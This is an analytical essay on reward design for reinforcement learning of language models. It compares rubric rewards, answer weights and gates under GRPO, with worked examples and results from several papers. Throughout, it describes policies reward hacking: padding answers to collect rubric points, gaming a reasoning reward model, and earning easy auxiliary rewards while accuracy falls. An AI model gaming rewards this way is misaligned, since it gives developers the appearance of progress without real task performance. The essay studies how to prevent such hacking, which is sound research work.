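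Less extreme pairs of answers need less weight, because a right answer beats a wrong one if the answer weight w is greater than the wrong answer's lead in rubric points. In the original bicarbonate example, B has 4.3 rubric points and A has 1.9, so any w above 2.4 puts A first, even though the whole rubric weighs 5.3. The dominance condition guarantees the right order even in the worst case, but a reward that doesn't meet it can still rank most answers correctly.

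### The archosaur example

Dr. SCI's published weights fall well short of it. Chen and colleagues keep Gunjal and colleagues' category weights (1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall) and add a weight of 4.0 for the final answer. One of their sample questions asks about the ancestral traits of archosaurs, the reptile group that includes crocodiles, dinosaurs and birds. The reference answer names four-chambered hearts and air-filled bones, and mentions air sacs that may have evolved for breathing.

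The rubric for this question has 14 items:

- Four Essential items cover the meaning of "ancestral trait", the heart, the bones, and how these traits set archosaurs apart.
- Four Important items cover the traits' advantages, their drawbacks, their evolutionary context, and anatomical detail.
- Two Optional items cover living examples and clear structure.
- Four Pitfall items cover misused terms, two factual mistakes (one about hearts and one about bones), and failing to compare archosaurs with any other reptiles.

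The judge's instructions count a response as passing a Pitfall item when it avoids the fault, so an avoided pitfall earns its 0.9. The total rubric weight is

$$W = 4(1.0) + 4(0.7) + 2(0.3) + 4(0.9) = 11$$

A perfect response earns 15 points, 4 of them for the correct final answer. A response that meets every rubric item but gets the final answer wrong scores 11/15 = 0.73. One that gets the final answer right, meets two Essential items and avoids all the pitfalls earns 4 + 2 + 3.6 = 9.6 points and scores 0.64, which is lower than the response with the wrong answer.

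A response can meet the whole rubric and still be marked wrong because the two tests look at different text. The judge reads the whole response when it marks the rubric. The answer check reads only the boxed final answer and is instructed to reject one that leaves out an important point of the reference. A response could explain everything well and then omit the air sacs from its box. To win, it would need only more than 9.6 of the 11 rubric points.

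The table shows how both responses score under the other formulas, along with a bare response that gives only the right final answer. The bare response makes no comparison with other reptiles, so it avoids only three of the pitfalls and has 2.7 rubric points.

| Reward | Wrong, meets all items | Right, two Essentials and all pitfalls avoided | Right, bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, w = 4 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
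| Additive, w = W = 11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Capped at 0.5, w = 4 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Base of 0.6 plus bonus | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With the cap, the fuller right answer scores higher than the wrong one, but the bare right answer still scores lower. The cap limits what a wrong answer can earn, but a right answer is still guaranteed only w/(w + W), which is 0.27 here. Raising the answer weight to 11 makes both right answers score higher than the wrong one. The two gated rewards do the same, although the product gives the bare right answer only a quarter of the maximum.

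The archosaur question isn't unusual. Dr. SCI's rubrics average 14.5 items, of which 4.3 are Essential. At a weight of 1.0 each, the Essential items outweigh the final answer, which has a weight of 4.0. The other 10.2 items weigh at least 0.3 each, so the average total rubric weight is at least 7.4 and probably much higher. Partial credit can therefore compensate for a wrong answer on a typical question, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write. Their weighting still did better than a plain rubric sum in their own experiments.

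### Why a higher weight may not be enough

GRPO makes every answer above the group's average more likely, so it can reinforce a wrong answer even when the right one ranks first. Suppose the final answer in the original bicarbonate example has a weight of 4. The four responses then have 5.9, 4.3, 1.7 and 1.2 points. A ranks first, with an advantage of +1.37. But B, which gives a tenth of the right dose, still has an advantage of +0.53, so training reinforces it too. Capping the reward at 0.5 doesn't help, because B's reward of 4.3/9.3 = 0.46 is already below the cap.

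Even an answer weight of 6, which satisfies the dominance condition for this rubric, leaves B above the average. If k of the G answers in a group are right, a wrong answer with d more rubric points than the group's average falls below the average reward only if

$$w > \frac{d\,G}{k}$$

B has 2.025 more rubric points than average, and one answer in four is right, so w, the weight on the final answer, would have to exceed 4 × 2.025 = 8.1. The required weight rises as right answers become rarer.

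When every answer in the group is wrong, raising the answer weight doesn't help. With a = 0 for every answer, the additive reward reduces to Ws/(w + W). GRPO's standardization cancels the constant factor W/(w + W), so the advantages are exactly those of a plain rubric sum. If A had recommended 100 mEq, for instance, all four answers would be wrong, and B's advantage would be +1.69 whether the final answer weighed 4 points or 4,000. The maximum for a group of four is +1.73. Such groups are likely on hard questions. When Chen and colleagues rated the difficulty of the archosaur question, Qwen3-32B, an open model much larger than the one they trained, failed it in all eight attempts.

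Li, Woo and colleagues also observe that when a group has no correct answers, standardization restores an auxiliary reward to full strength, however small its weight. With one flawed reward, every auxiliary weight they tried on the smaller of their two main models, down to 0.1, eventually led to collapse.

Other ways of calculating advantages reduce the reward for rubric points in groups where every final answer is wrong, but don't remove it. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, giving the final answer more weight makes the updates in these groups smaller, but they still favor the responses with the most rubric points. The main version of V-Rubrics standardizes the final answer and each rubric item separately before adding them up. When every final answer is wrong, the final-answer term is 0 and the rubric items keep their half of the weight, so only the rubric scores determine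 which responses become more likely.

Li, Woo and colleagues also offer a simple model of how this affects a policy over many updates. The policy can choose between an easy strategy that always earns the auxiliary reward and a hard one that aims for the right answer. Suppose no answer can earn both rewards and the hard strategy succeeds one time in ten. The hard strategy then has the higher expected reward only if correctness is weighted more than ten times as heavily as the auxiliary reward.

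When the correctness and auxiliary rewards are treated equally, GRPO provably ends up with the easy strategy wherever it starts. When the auxiliary reward counts only if the answer is right, GRPO provably ends up with the hard strategy, provided it sometimes succeeds. The proofs cover a single question with three possible actions, two yes-or-no rewards and averaged updates, so they are better evidence of which strategy each reward favors than of how a real training run will end.

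A hard gate gives every answer in an all-wrong group a reward of 0, which removes the rubric's influence there, but the policy then learns nothing from the question. A cap removes only part of that influence. In the archosaur example, a wrong answer reaches the cap of 0.5 at 7.5 of the 11 rubric points, so the policy still gains by collecting rubric items up to that level and earns nothing for items beyond it.

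The gate also has to cover every part of the reward. Suppose a group in *StructReward* contains eight wrong answers, seven in the required format and one not. The format reward is worth only 0.10, but standardization gives the seven well-formatted wrong answers an advantage of +0.38 each and the other one −2.65. *StructReward* skips groups whose rewards are nearly identical, but a difference of 0.10 is far too large to trigger that rule.

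When every answer in a group is right, the gate has no effect. The answer's contribution is the same for every response, so it cancels when advantages are computed. The additive reward, the capped reward, the product, and the base plus bonus all produce the same advantages as a plain rubric sum, whatever the values of w and b.

Standardization can then turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. Leng and colleagues show this with an algorithm that standardizes correctness and a gated auxiliary reward separately, then adds them. If all eight answers in a group are correct and seven have the same auxiliary reward, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.47 for scoring just 0.01 lower. If four of the eight are wrong and the four correct ones earn the full auxiliary reward, each wrong answer gets only −1.87.

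Ordinary GRPO behaves similarly with a rubric. Suppose eight responses to the archosaur question all have the right final answer. Seven meet every rubric item, and the eighth misses only one because it cites no living examples. That Optional item is worth 0.3 of the 15 points, or 0.02 of the reward, but the response that misses it gets an advantage of −2.65.

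## What did the Dr. SCI experiments find?

When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on a plain weighted average of rubric items, its answers grew long while accuracy rose only slightly. They called this pattern "point-chasing" and added the final-answer term to prevent it. With the term, the same policy scored higher on two science benchmarks. The experiments provide less evidence about why the scores rose, and they don't compare weighting the term heavily with using it as a gate.

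### The dataset and the training setup

The Dr. SCI dataset has 1,006,701 questions from four public collections, one of which is the science set of Gunjal and colleagues. A rule can check the answers to about 461,000 of them, and the other 545,000 are open-ended. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt every question eight times to rate its difficulty, and discarded the questions it always got right. They then had a language model write a rubric for each open-ended question. They told it to write 7 to 10 items, but the rubrics average 14.5. They also told it to include an Essential item on the conclusion whenever a question needs a clear conclusion, so even the plain rubric can give some credit for the right answer.

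The reward comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised training on 50,000 solutions by stronger models. The model ran in thinking mode, reasoning at length before it responded. GRPO then sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions per step, with a limit of 14,336 tokens per answer.

The judge, Qwen3-4B, is no larger than the policy. It marks one rubric item per call and checks the boxed final answer in a separate call. Only the answer check includes the reference answer, so adding the final-answer term changes the weights and also gives the judge extra information. In the HealthBench experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, showing the judge the reference answer brought much of the benefit of a rubric. Some of the improvement in Dr. SCI could also come from the judge seeing the reference answer.

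### Comparing the rewards

Chen and colleagues tested each policy on GPQA-Diamond and on GPQA-General, an open-ended version they made by having GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions. One question asks for an energy difference large enough to distinguish two quantum states. The multiple-choice version has one correct option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, while the open-ended version accepts any value well above 10⁻⁷.

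| Training reward | Questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | None | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Model-judged right or wrong | 100K open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Plain rubric average | 100K open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric plus answer term | 100K open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule-checked answer | 100K checkable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Mixed: rule-checked answer, or rubric plus answer term | 100K checkable, 53K open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

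Adding the answer term to the rubric raised the scores by 2.1 and 4.9 points. Adding the rubric to the model-judged answer raised them by 8.1 and 13.8 points, mainly because the policy trained on the model's verdict alone collapsed. The second comparison therefore has no working answer-only baseline on open-ended questions, so it can't show how much a rubric adds to a reliable answer check.

Training on rule-checked answers without a rubric beat every open-ended run on GPQA-Diamond, but on GPQA-General it scored 2.8 points lower than the rubric with the answer term. The run that mixed both kinds of question did best on both benchmarks, but it had 50% more questions than the others. Chen and colleagues didn't try the same mixture with a plain rubric, so its result is evidence for combining the two kinds of question but not for the answer term.

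The 2.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is small. It amounts to about four questions, since the benchmark has only 198 (*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, 2026). A single pass through 198 questions can't produce a score of 50.8%, so the scores must be averages over several attempts. Averaging reduces random variation from testing but not from training, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPQA-Diamond scores varied by several points between runs of the same training.

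The 4.9-point gain on GPQA-General is stronger evidence, but the test resembles the training reward. Chen and colleagues grade it with the same instructions they use for the answer check, under which a boxed answer fails if it leaves out a key point. The policy trained with the answer term was rewarded for putting a complete answer in the box. The plain-rubric policy could earn most of its points in the text above the box, so it may sometimes have produced the right answer but boxed too little of it.

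The starting score on GPQA-General is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of supervised training data, Chen and colleagues test what appears to be the same starting policy before and after training on 100,000 checkable questions. The GPQA-Diamond scores, 47.5 and 52.4, match the table exactly, but the GPQA-General scores are 24.6 and 30.4, compared with 16.3 and 20.8 in the table. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they used a different grader, that could account for it, and the ranking of the rewards would still hold. But if 24.6 is the right starting point for the table, the policy trained with the answer term lost a point on GPQA-General, and the plain-rubric policy lost almost six.

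The choice of baseline also matters, because Chen and colleagues compared their reward only with the item-by-item average, not with the single overall score that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

### The evidence on length

Both runs started from the same policy. After 100 steps, or roughly one pass through its 100,000 questions, the plain-rubric run averaged more than 8,192 tokens per answer. Answers in the rule-checked run averaged about 6,300 tokens, and that policy improved more on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rubric policy was writing unnecessarily long answers to collect points from many rubric items.

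The two runs differ in their training questions as well as their reward. One policy trained on open-ended questions and the other on questions with short, checkable answers. The archosaur question asks for "a detailed explanation", and a policy that trains on many such requests may write more under any reward. A fairer comparison would use the same open-ended questions with and without the answer term. Chen and colleagues trained both policies, but the paper appears to give no length for the one with the answer term. That policy's accuracy results are consistent with less padding but can't establish it.

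The paper also doesn't give separate lengths for the reasoning and the final response, so it is unclear which one grew. In thinking mode, most of the tokens may be reasoning. The judge marks a final response that the training code extracts from the full output. If the extraction removes the reasoning, as seems likely, extra reasoning can't earn rubric points directly, and only a longer final response would count as padding to chase points. The paper prints four examples of judging errors, all from the model-judged reward, but no example of a padded rubric answer.

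In their medical experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same questions before and after training, so their results are better evidence that rubric rewards cause padding. Chen and colleagues show that long answers accompanied a weak improvement in a second field, but they don't establish whether the answer term made answers shorter.

### Does a wider reward spread explain the improvement?

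Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a wider spread of rewards. They measured the spread on 1,000 random responses for each reward. Under the plain rubric, most rewards lay between 0.3 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.097. Adding the answer term raised the standard deviation to 0.238. They argue that this strengthens the signal for GRPO, which is weak when rewards are so close together.

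But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to all the rewards in the group, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also points out. Scaling up the plain rubric rewards until their standard deviation reached 0.238 would therefore have left every advantage the same. Chen and colleagues list GRPO among their settings and don't mention leaving out the division.

The argument works better for algorithms that don't divide. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance slows learning when a policy-gradient method maximizes the reward directly. Even for these algorithms, a problem with scale alone is easy to correct. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) drops the division and multiplies every advantage by 6, and its policy improved faster than with the division.

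Chen and colleagues' figures for random responses also combine reward differences between questions, some of which are easier than others, with differences between answers to the same question. GRPO removes the differences between questions by comparing answers only within a group. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that 17.6% of the variance in rubric rewards for science questions lay within groups of eight answers, compared with 15.7% for medical questions. If the science figure held for Dr. SCI, the plain rubric's spread within a group would be about 0.097 × √0.176 = 0.04. Nobody has published the corresponding share for the reward with the answer term.

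In the same experiment, the model-judged reward produced the worst policy even though its standard deviation was 0.124, higher than the plain rubric's, so a wider spread of rewards did not always lead to a better policy.

Spread can still matter because of noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus an error:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

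If the true values in a group are close together, errors make up much of the difference between rewards, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting error in the update for each question. With the same amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that bound.

Rubric marks are noisy enough to make this a concern. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark the same science answers repeatedly. Its verdicts on individual items agreed 95% of the time, but when two answers to a question had different rubric scores, they kept the same order only 71% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller judge, probably makes more mistakes. On the archosaur rubric, one wrong verdict on an Essential item moves the plain rubric score by 1/11, or 0.09, which is more than twice the estimated spread within a group.

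With the answer term, such a mistake matters less because the same item counts for only 1/15 of the reward. But a mistake in the answer check changes the reward by 4/15, or about 0.27. Whether the wider spread is proportionally less noisy therefore depends on the answer check's accuracy, and Chen and colleagues don't report its error rate.

The pattern of rewards in a group can also matter, even with the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. Other things being equal, a group with four right answers out of eight produces an update about 1.5 times as large as a group with one. The size of the update depends on how evenly the group is split between right and wrong answers, not on how many points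 a right answer earns.

A simpler explanation is that the answer term changes which answers GRPO reinforces. In the bicarbonate example, a weight of 4 on the final answer moves the brief correct answer from below the group's average to first place. The advantages have a standard deviation of 1 with or without that weight, so the update favors different answers, but the advantages don't get larger overall.

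*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the source of the spread in rewards matters. It trained two models on physics questions with a rubric covering correctness, the physical principle, the units and the reasoning. With the full rubric, rewards differed within 89% of groups for one model and 95% for the other, compared with 28% and 39% for correctness alone. But correctness accounted for only 52% and 63% of the variance within groups, which means much of the signal was about something other than getting the answer right. Adding the other items didn't make answers more accurate during training, and the models improved on those items instead.

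### A weight, a gate or both?

Chen and colleagues describe the gate as optional. Their settings list an answer weight of 4.0, but the paper doesn't say whether the reported run also used a gate. They tried no other weight and never compared the weighted reward with a gated one. The 2.1- and 4.9-point gains therefore come from a rubric combined with some form of answer term, and we can't tell how much, if any, came from a gate.

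MiniByte-666 rebuilt the dataset and training pipeline in *Dr. SCI*, an unofficial code repository. The resulting thinking-mode model scored 62.7 on GPQA-Diamond and 31.2 on GPQA-General, close to the 63.2 and 32.4 that Chen and colleagues report for their full pipeline. The repository describes the answer weight of 4.0 and mentions no gate, but this is one programmer's reading of the paper and doesn't settle the matter.

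The reproduction also doesn't test the reward, because MiniByte-666 shows no run with a plain rubric for comparison. Most of the improvement comes before reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' version, supervised training on a million solutions raised the base model's GPQA-Diamond score from 36.7 to 59.2, and reinforcement learning added the last four points. A reproduction could therefore come close to the final score even if the answer term contributed little.

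If the gate only capped the reward for wrong answers at 0.5, it may have made little difference. With the archosaur weights, the cap lowers a wrong answer's reward only when its rubric score exceeds 0.68. Chen and colleagues say that plain rubric rewards typically fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cap would have affected few answers unless training pushed rubric scores much higher. A gate that gave wrong answers zero reward would have changed the reward of almost every wrong answer in the run.

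## Does hard gating beat weighting in direct comparisons?

Training the same model on the same questions with and without a gate, changing only the reward for wrong answers, can show what the gate contributes. Four projects have done roughly this, for programming, mathematical proofs, competition mathematics, and question answering with a search tool. The gated reward usually produced the more accurate model. Its advantage is clearest over a reward that counts the final answer and the reasoning equally. The advantage is less certain over a reward that already ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and in one project it came with longer answers.

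None of the four comparisons gated a question-specific rubric like those of Gunjal and colleagues. The extra rewards they tested were for reasoning quality, brevity, or good use of a search tool. The results apply to rubrics only to the extent that rubric points, like these rewards, are easier to earn than right answers.

### Gates and equal sums

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open programming model, to write out its reasoning and then a program. The program scores 1 if it passes every test case and 0 otherwise, so checking the answer needs no judge. A separate reward model gives the reasoning a process score from 0 to 1. To train that reward model, they had a larger model write some reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model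 learned from pairs of these versions to prefer the better one.

The comparison covers three ways of combining the answer check a with the process score p. All three include the same reward for correct formatting.

- Direct addition gives a + p.
- The soft gate gives a + tp, where t is the share of test cases that the program passes.
- The hard gate gives a + ap, so only fully correct programs earn anything for their reasoning.

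Each version was trained for 500 steps and tested regularly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The hard gate did best and direct addition did worst. Under direct addition, the policy learned within the first 50 steps to write reasoning that got a near-maximum process score from the reward model, but its performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated.

Under the hard gate, the process score rose slowly and stayed moderate. Fan and colleagues don't say whether they plot the score before or after gating. If they plot it after, every failed program counts as 0 and lowers the average, which may partly explain the result. The LiveCodeBench results are therefore better evidence than the process scores, although the paper presents them only as curves, without exact figures.

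Direct addition is also a weak baseline because it weights the tests and the reasoning equally, so a failed program with perfect-looking reasoning can score the same as a correct one. Fan and colleagues didn't try giving the tests a larger weight.

The main result comes from a longer run of 1,600 steps. The hard-gated policy averaged 58.5% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for a policy rewarded only for correct programs and formatting. It also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench. This comparison shows the benefit of adding a gated process score to an answer check, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The shorter output may come from the reward model, since some of the improved versions in its training data had redundant steps removed.

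*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), the book that proposes the smooth gate, describes a similar failure over a longer period. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed search commands.

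At step 500, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when the outputs grew long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma then multiplied the bonus and penalties by the smooth gate, so that they had little effect when the answer was wrong, and reports that the reward hacking stopped.

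Verma's final recipe combines the gate with Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too uniform. In a later test, Verma removed the gate but apparently kept Clip-Cov, and the policy got worse but didn't collapse. The lack of a gate therefore can't fully explain the original collapse.

The size of the improvement is unknown. Verma gives no accuracy figures for the run without the gate. The best gated version averaged 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. The ungated run's 26.8% at step 500 falls between the two. Because the book is one developer's account of training logs, it is poor evidence of how much a gate helps, though it is useful for seeing how this kind of failure develops.

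### When right answers already rank first

A stronger competitor for the hard gate is a reward that meets the dominance condition, under which every right answer outscores every wrong one. Fan and colleagues' soft gate meets it because a program that fails any test earns less than 1, while a correct program earns at least 1. The soft gate still did worse than the hard gate, so scoring right answers above wrong ones wasn't enough. One likely reason is that when every program in a group fails, the soft gate still rewards those with more convincing reasoning, provided they pass some tests.

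Tu and colleagues also tested this point, using problems with three parts that build on one another. The last part usually asks for a proof. During training, the prompt included human-written solutions to the first two parts as hints, but at test time the model had to solve the last part without them.

The paper compares three versions of the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The hard gate is the paper's base-plus-bonus reward, with a base of 0.6. The ungated version is a weighted sum of correctness and the judge's rating of the reasoning. The soft gate is somewhere between the two and gives wrong proofs some reward, but the paper doesn't include its formula.

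| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers with a reasoning rating of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

Each group in this experiment contains only two answers, which is unusual and makes it easier to see what the gate could have changed. When the two rewards differ, GRPO gives the higher one a positive advantage and the lower one an equal negative advantage, regardless of how far apart they are. If the version without a gate kept the same proportions, with 0.6 for correctness and up to 0.4 for reasoning, a correct proof would earn at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.4.

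Under that assumption, the gate matters only when both proofs are wrong. It then stops the policy from learning anything from the pair, whereas an ungated policy would learn to imitate the wrong proof with the better rating. The experiment therefore tests whether learning from the better of two wrong proofs helps a policy, and in this case the policy did slightly better with the gate.

The same reasoning applies to the soft gate. If it only scales down the reasoning reward for wrong proofs, GRPO cancels the scaling, and the soft gate gives the same advantages as no gate. The one-problem difference between the soft-gate and no-gate versions could easily be chance.

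### How strong is the evidence from the proofs?

Tu and colleagues trained on 105 problems and tested on 46, so the hard gate's lead is two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. The hard gate's score is an average over three training runs, whose models solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. They don't say whether the other two scores are also averages.

Gaps of 4.3 and 6.5 percentage points are hard to distinguish from chance. Tu and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the comparison of gates, but they do report one for the effect of hints on another model of similar size. The estimated gain there was 15.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 26.1, or about 11 points either side. If the uncertainty is similar for the gates, both gaps are compatible with no effect.

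The choice of settings also favors the hard gate. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of the base reward and the rating needed for a full bonus, and the one they chose scored 45.65%. The other eight ranged from 39.4% to 42.8% and averaged 41.6%, about the same as the soft gate's score. Tu and colleagues take the low scores of the two alternatives as support for the hard gate, but most hard-gated settings beat the soft gate by at most one problem, if at all. The paper reports no similar search for the best soft-gated or ungated reward.

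The last column of the table looks like more direct evidence that the gate prevents reward hacking. But the 0% can't describe the judge's actual ratings of the test answers. If every wrong answer had a rating of 2 or less, and every correct one had the maximum of 5, the average rating would be

$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 = 3.37$$

The paper reports an average of 3.89. The 0% most likely means that no wrong answer earned reward for its reasoning, which is true of any hard gate by definition. The other two percentages may still describe how often wrong proofs looked convincing in the runs without a hard gate, but the hard-gated run has no comparable figure.

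A model, OpenAI's o3-mini, also decides which proofs are correct. It compares each proof with a human-written solution, both to set the reward during training and to mark the test. Tu and colleagues checked its marking on answers from the hint experiments, and two of them agreed with it on 19 of 20 randomly chosen answers. But when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 marked the same sets of 46 answers, their totals were one to three problems lower than o3-mini's. The choice of judge can therefore change a score by as much as the choice of gate did. A different judge might lower all three scores in the table equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but nobody has checked whether it would.

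The hints had a larger effect than the gate. Training without hints gave 30.43%, so the version without a gate kept more than half of the improvement that Tu and colleagues report for their full method.

### Lowering the weight of an easy reward

The most informative comparison, in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), varies both the weight and the gate. The model received one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and a second, non-rubric reward for keeping its response to 4,000 tokens or fewer. In the gated version, a short response earned the second reward only if the answer was also correct.

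They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model that exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its attempts at AIME problems before this training. They tried four weights for the brevity reward, with and without the gate, and repeated each run with two algorithms, GRPO and their own GDPO. GDPO standardizes the correctness and brevity rewards separately within each group, adds them, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch.

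The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit. The untrained model scored 55.4%.

| Weight of brevity | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gated | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.3 (29.2) | 53.1 (0.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| 0.75 | 51.2 (2.5) | 55.5 (38.3) | 54.4 (1.5) | 56.0 (31.9) |
| 0.5 | 52.1 (2.3) | 56.5 (43.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 57.7 (32.1) |
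| 0.25 | 53.3 (4.9) | 56.8 (51.2) | 54.7 (3.9) | 57.7 (32.8) |

Any brevity weight below 1 meets the dominance condition, but reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected length. With GRPO, the share of responses over the limit stayed between 2.1% and 2.5%, and accuracy rose by only one or two points. Adding the gate at full weight affected length much more. With GRPO, the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. With GDPO, the share over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%.

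This is partly because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model without the gate, it earned nearly the full brevity reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Lowering the brevity weight does little to prevent this under GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, standardization cancels the weight, so training still favors short answers over long ones. The gate removes that preference, and in the gated runs of the 7B model, accuracy during training fell only slightly at first and then recovered.

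The gate's gain in accuracy came with longer responses. With GRPO, a brevity weight of 0.25 without the gate gave the same AIME accuracy as the gate at full weight, 53.3%, but only 4.9% of its responses were over the length limit, compared with 29.2% for the gate. Across all five mathematics benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the lower weight averaged 68.8% accuracy with 2.1% of responses over the limit, while the gate at full weight averaged 68.3% with 10.7% over.

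GRPO reached its highest average accuracy, 70.6%, with both the gate and a weight of 0.25, although 20.2% of responses were too long. Liu and colleagues didn't try weights below 0.25, so a smaller weight without the gate might have reached a similar balance.

The case for the gate is stronger with GDPO. At full weight, the gated version averaged 70.4% accuracy, with 4.9% of responses over the length limit. The most accurate ungated version averaged 69.3%, with 1.6% over. Someone who cares more about accuracy than length would choose the gate, but it improves accuracy by only about one point.

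The AIME figures also warrant some caution because the competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of luck in any one attempt, but they don't report repeated training runs for mathematics. Their conclusion about length is more secure than the one about accuracy, because adding the gate raised the share of long responses on AIME at every weight and with both algorithms, usually by a wide margin.

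Gating a brevity reward lets the policy write more, because the ungated reward encourages short wrong answers. Gating a rubric might instead lead the policy to write less, because an ungated rubric tends to encourage long wrong answers. The finding that carries over to rubrics is that an easy reward can keep most of its influence even when its weight is low enough to rank every right answer above every wrong one.

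### Standardizing each reward separately

The gate helped more with GDPO than with GRPO. At full weight, it left GRPO's average across the five benchmarks unchanged at 68.3%, but raised GDPO's from 68.8% to 70.4%. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before standardizing them. In a group of two answers, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better answer earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives that answer a larger advantage for earning both.

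GDPO also did better than GRPO on a task without a gate. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Over five training runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO.

Verma tried four versions of the same basic idea on the search agent, and all four failed. The first standardized all five parts of the reward separately and did worse than the gated sum. The second became unstable and crashed. The third included gates but ran out of memory around step 213, having learned nothing. The fourth had made no progress by about step 250. Verma also calls the method GDPO but says it differs from Liu and colleagues' method, so the results are hard to compare directly.

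Verma blames the failure on the parts of the reward being related. For example, a model that searches more tends to find better support for its answer but also receives a larger penalty for searching. If the parts are standardized separately, they can push the policy in opposite directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because correctness and brevity also conflict in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where separate standardization worked.

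The number of rewards may matter more. Standardizing gives every reward the same spread within a group, as long as its values differ. With equal weights, correctness is then one of two equally strong signals in the mathematics experiments, but one of five in Verma's search agent. In notes on the fourth version, Verma describes the signal from correct answers as diluted, which is consistent with this explanation. In Verma's gated sum, correctness counts in full and also controls how much the other four rewards can add.

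The final rescaling step is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it, and Verma describes no such step. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The same problem would be worse with a 14-item rubric if each item were standardized separately and weighted equally, because the final answer would be only one of 15 signals.

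## Does the gate stop padding among answers that are already correct?

A hard gate alone does not stop padding among correct answers. It takes rubric points away from wrong answers, but a correct answer still earns more for each additional rubric item it meets. If a policy can meet those items by adding text, it has the same incentive to pad correct answers as it had without the gate. Researchers have tried penalizing length and changing what the rubric rewards. Two of the length penalties shortened answers with no clear loss of accuracy. One of the modified rubric rewards, which penalizes unneeded and false sentences, cut length by more than half and kept most of the rubric coverage.

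### Two right answers

Suppose two answers to a question both pass the answer check, and the longer one also meets more of the rubric. Their rubric scores are 0.6 and 0.8. The reward for a right answer is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the rubric score, so they earn 0.96 and 0.98, which looks like almost no difference. But GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.97 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.01:

$$A_1 = \frac{0.96 - 0.97}{0.01} = -1, \qquad A_2 = \frac{0.98 - 0.97}{0.01} = +1$$

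Training penalizes the shorter correct answer exactly as much as it would penalize a wrong answer paired with a correct one. Cutting the rubric's share of the reward from 0.1 to 0.001 would change nothing, because the answer term cancels when every answer in the group is correct.

Training should favor the longer answer if it explains why doctors replace only part of a patient's bicarbonate deficit, but not if it adds an unnecessary disclaimer. The longer answer gets the same reward in both cases.

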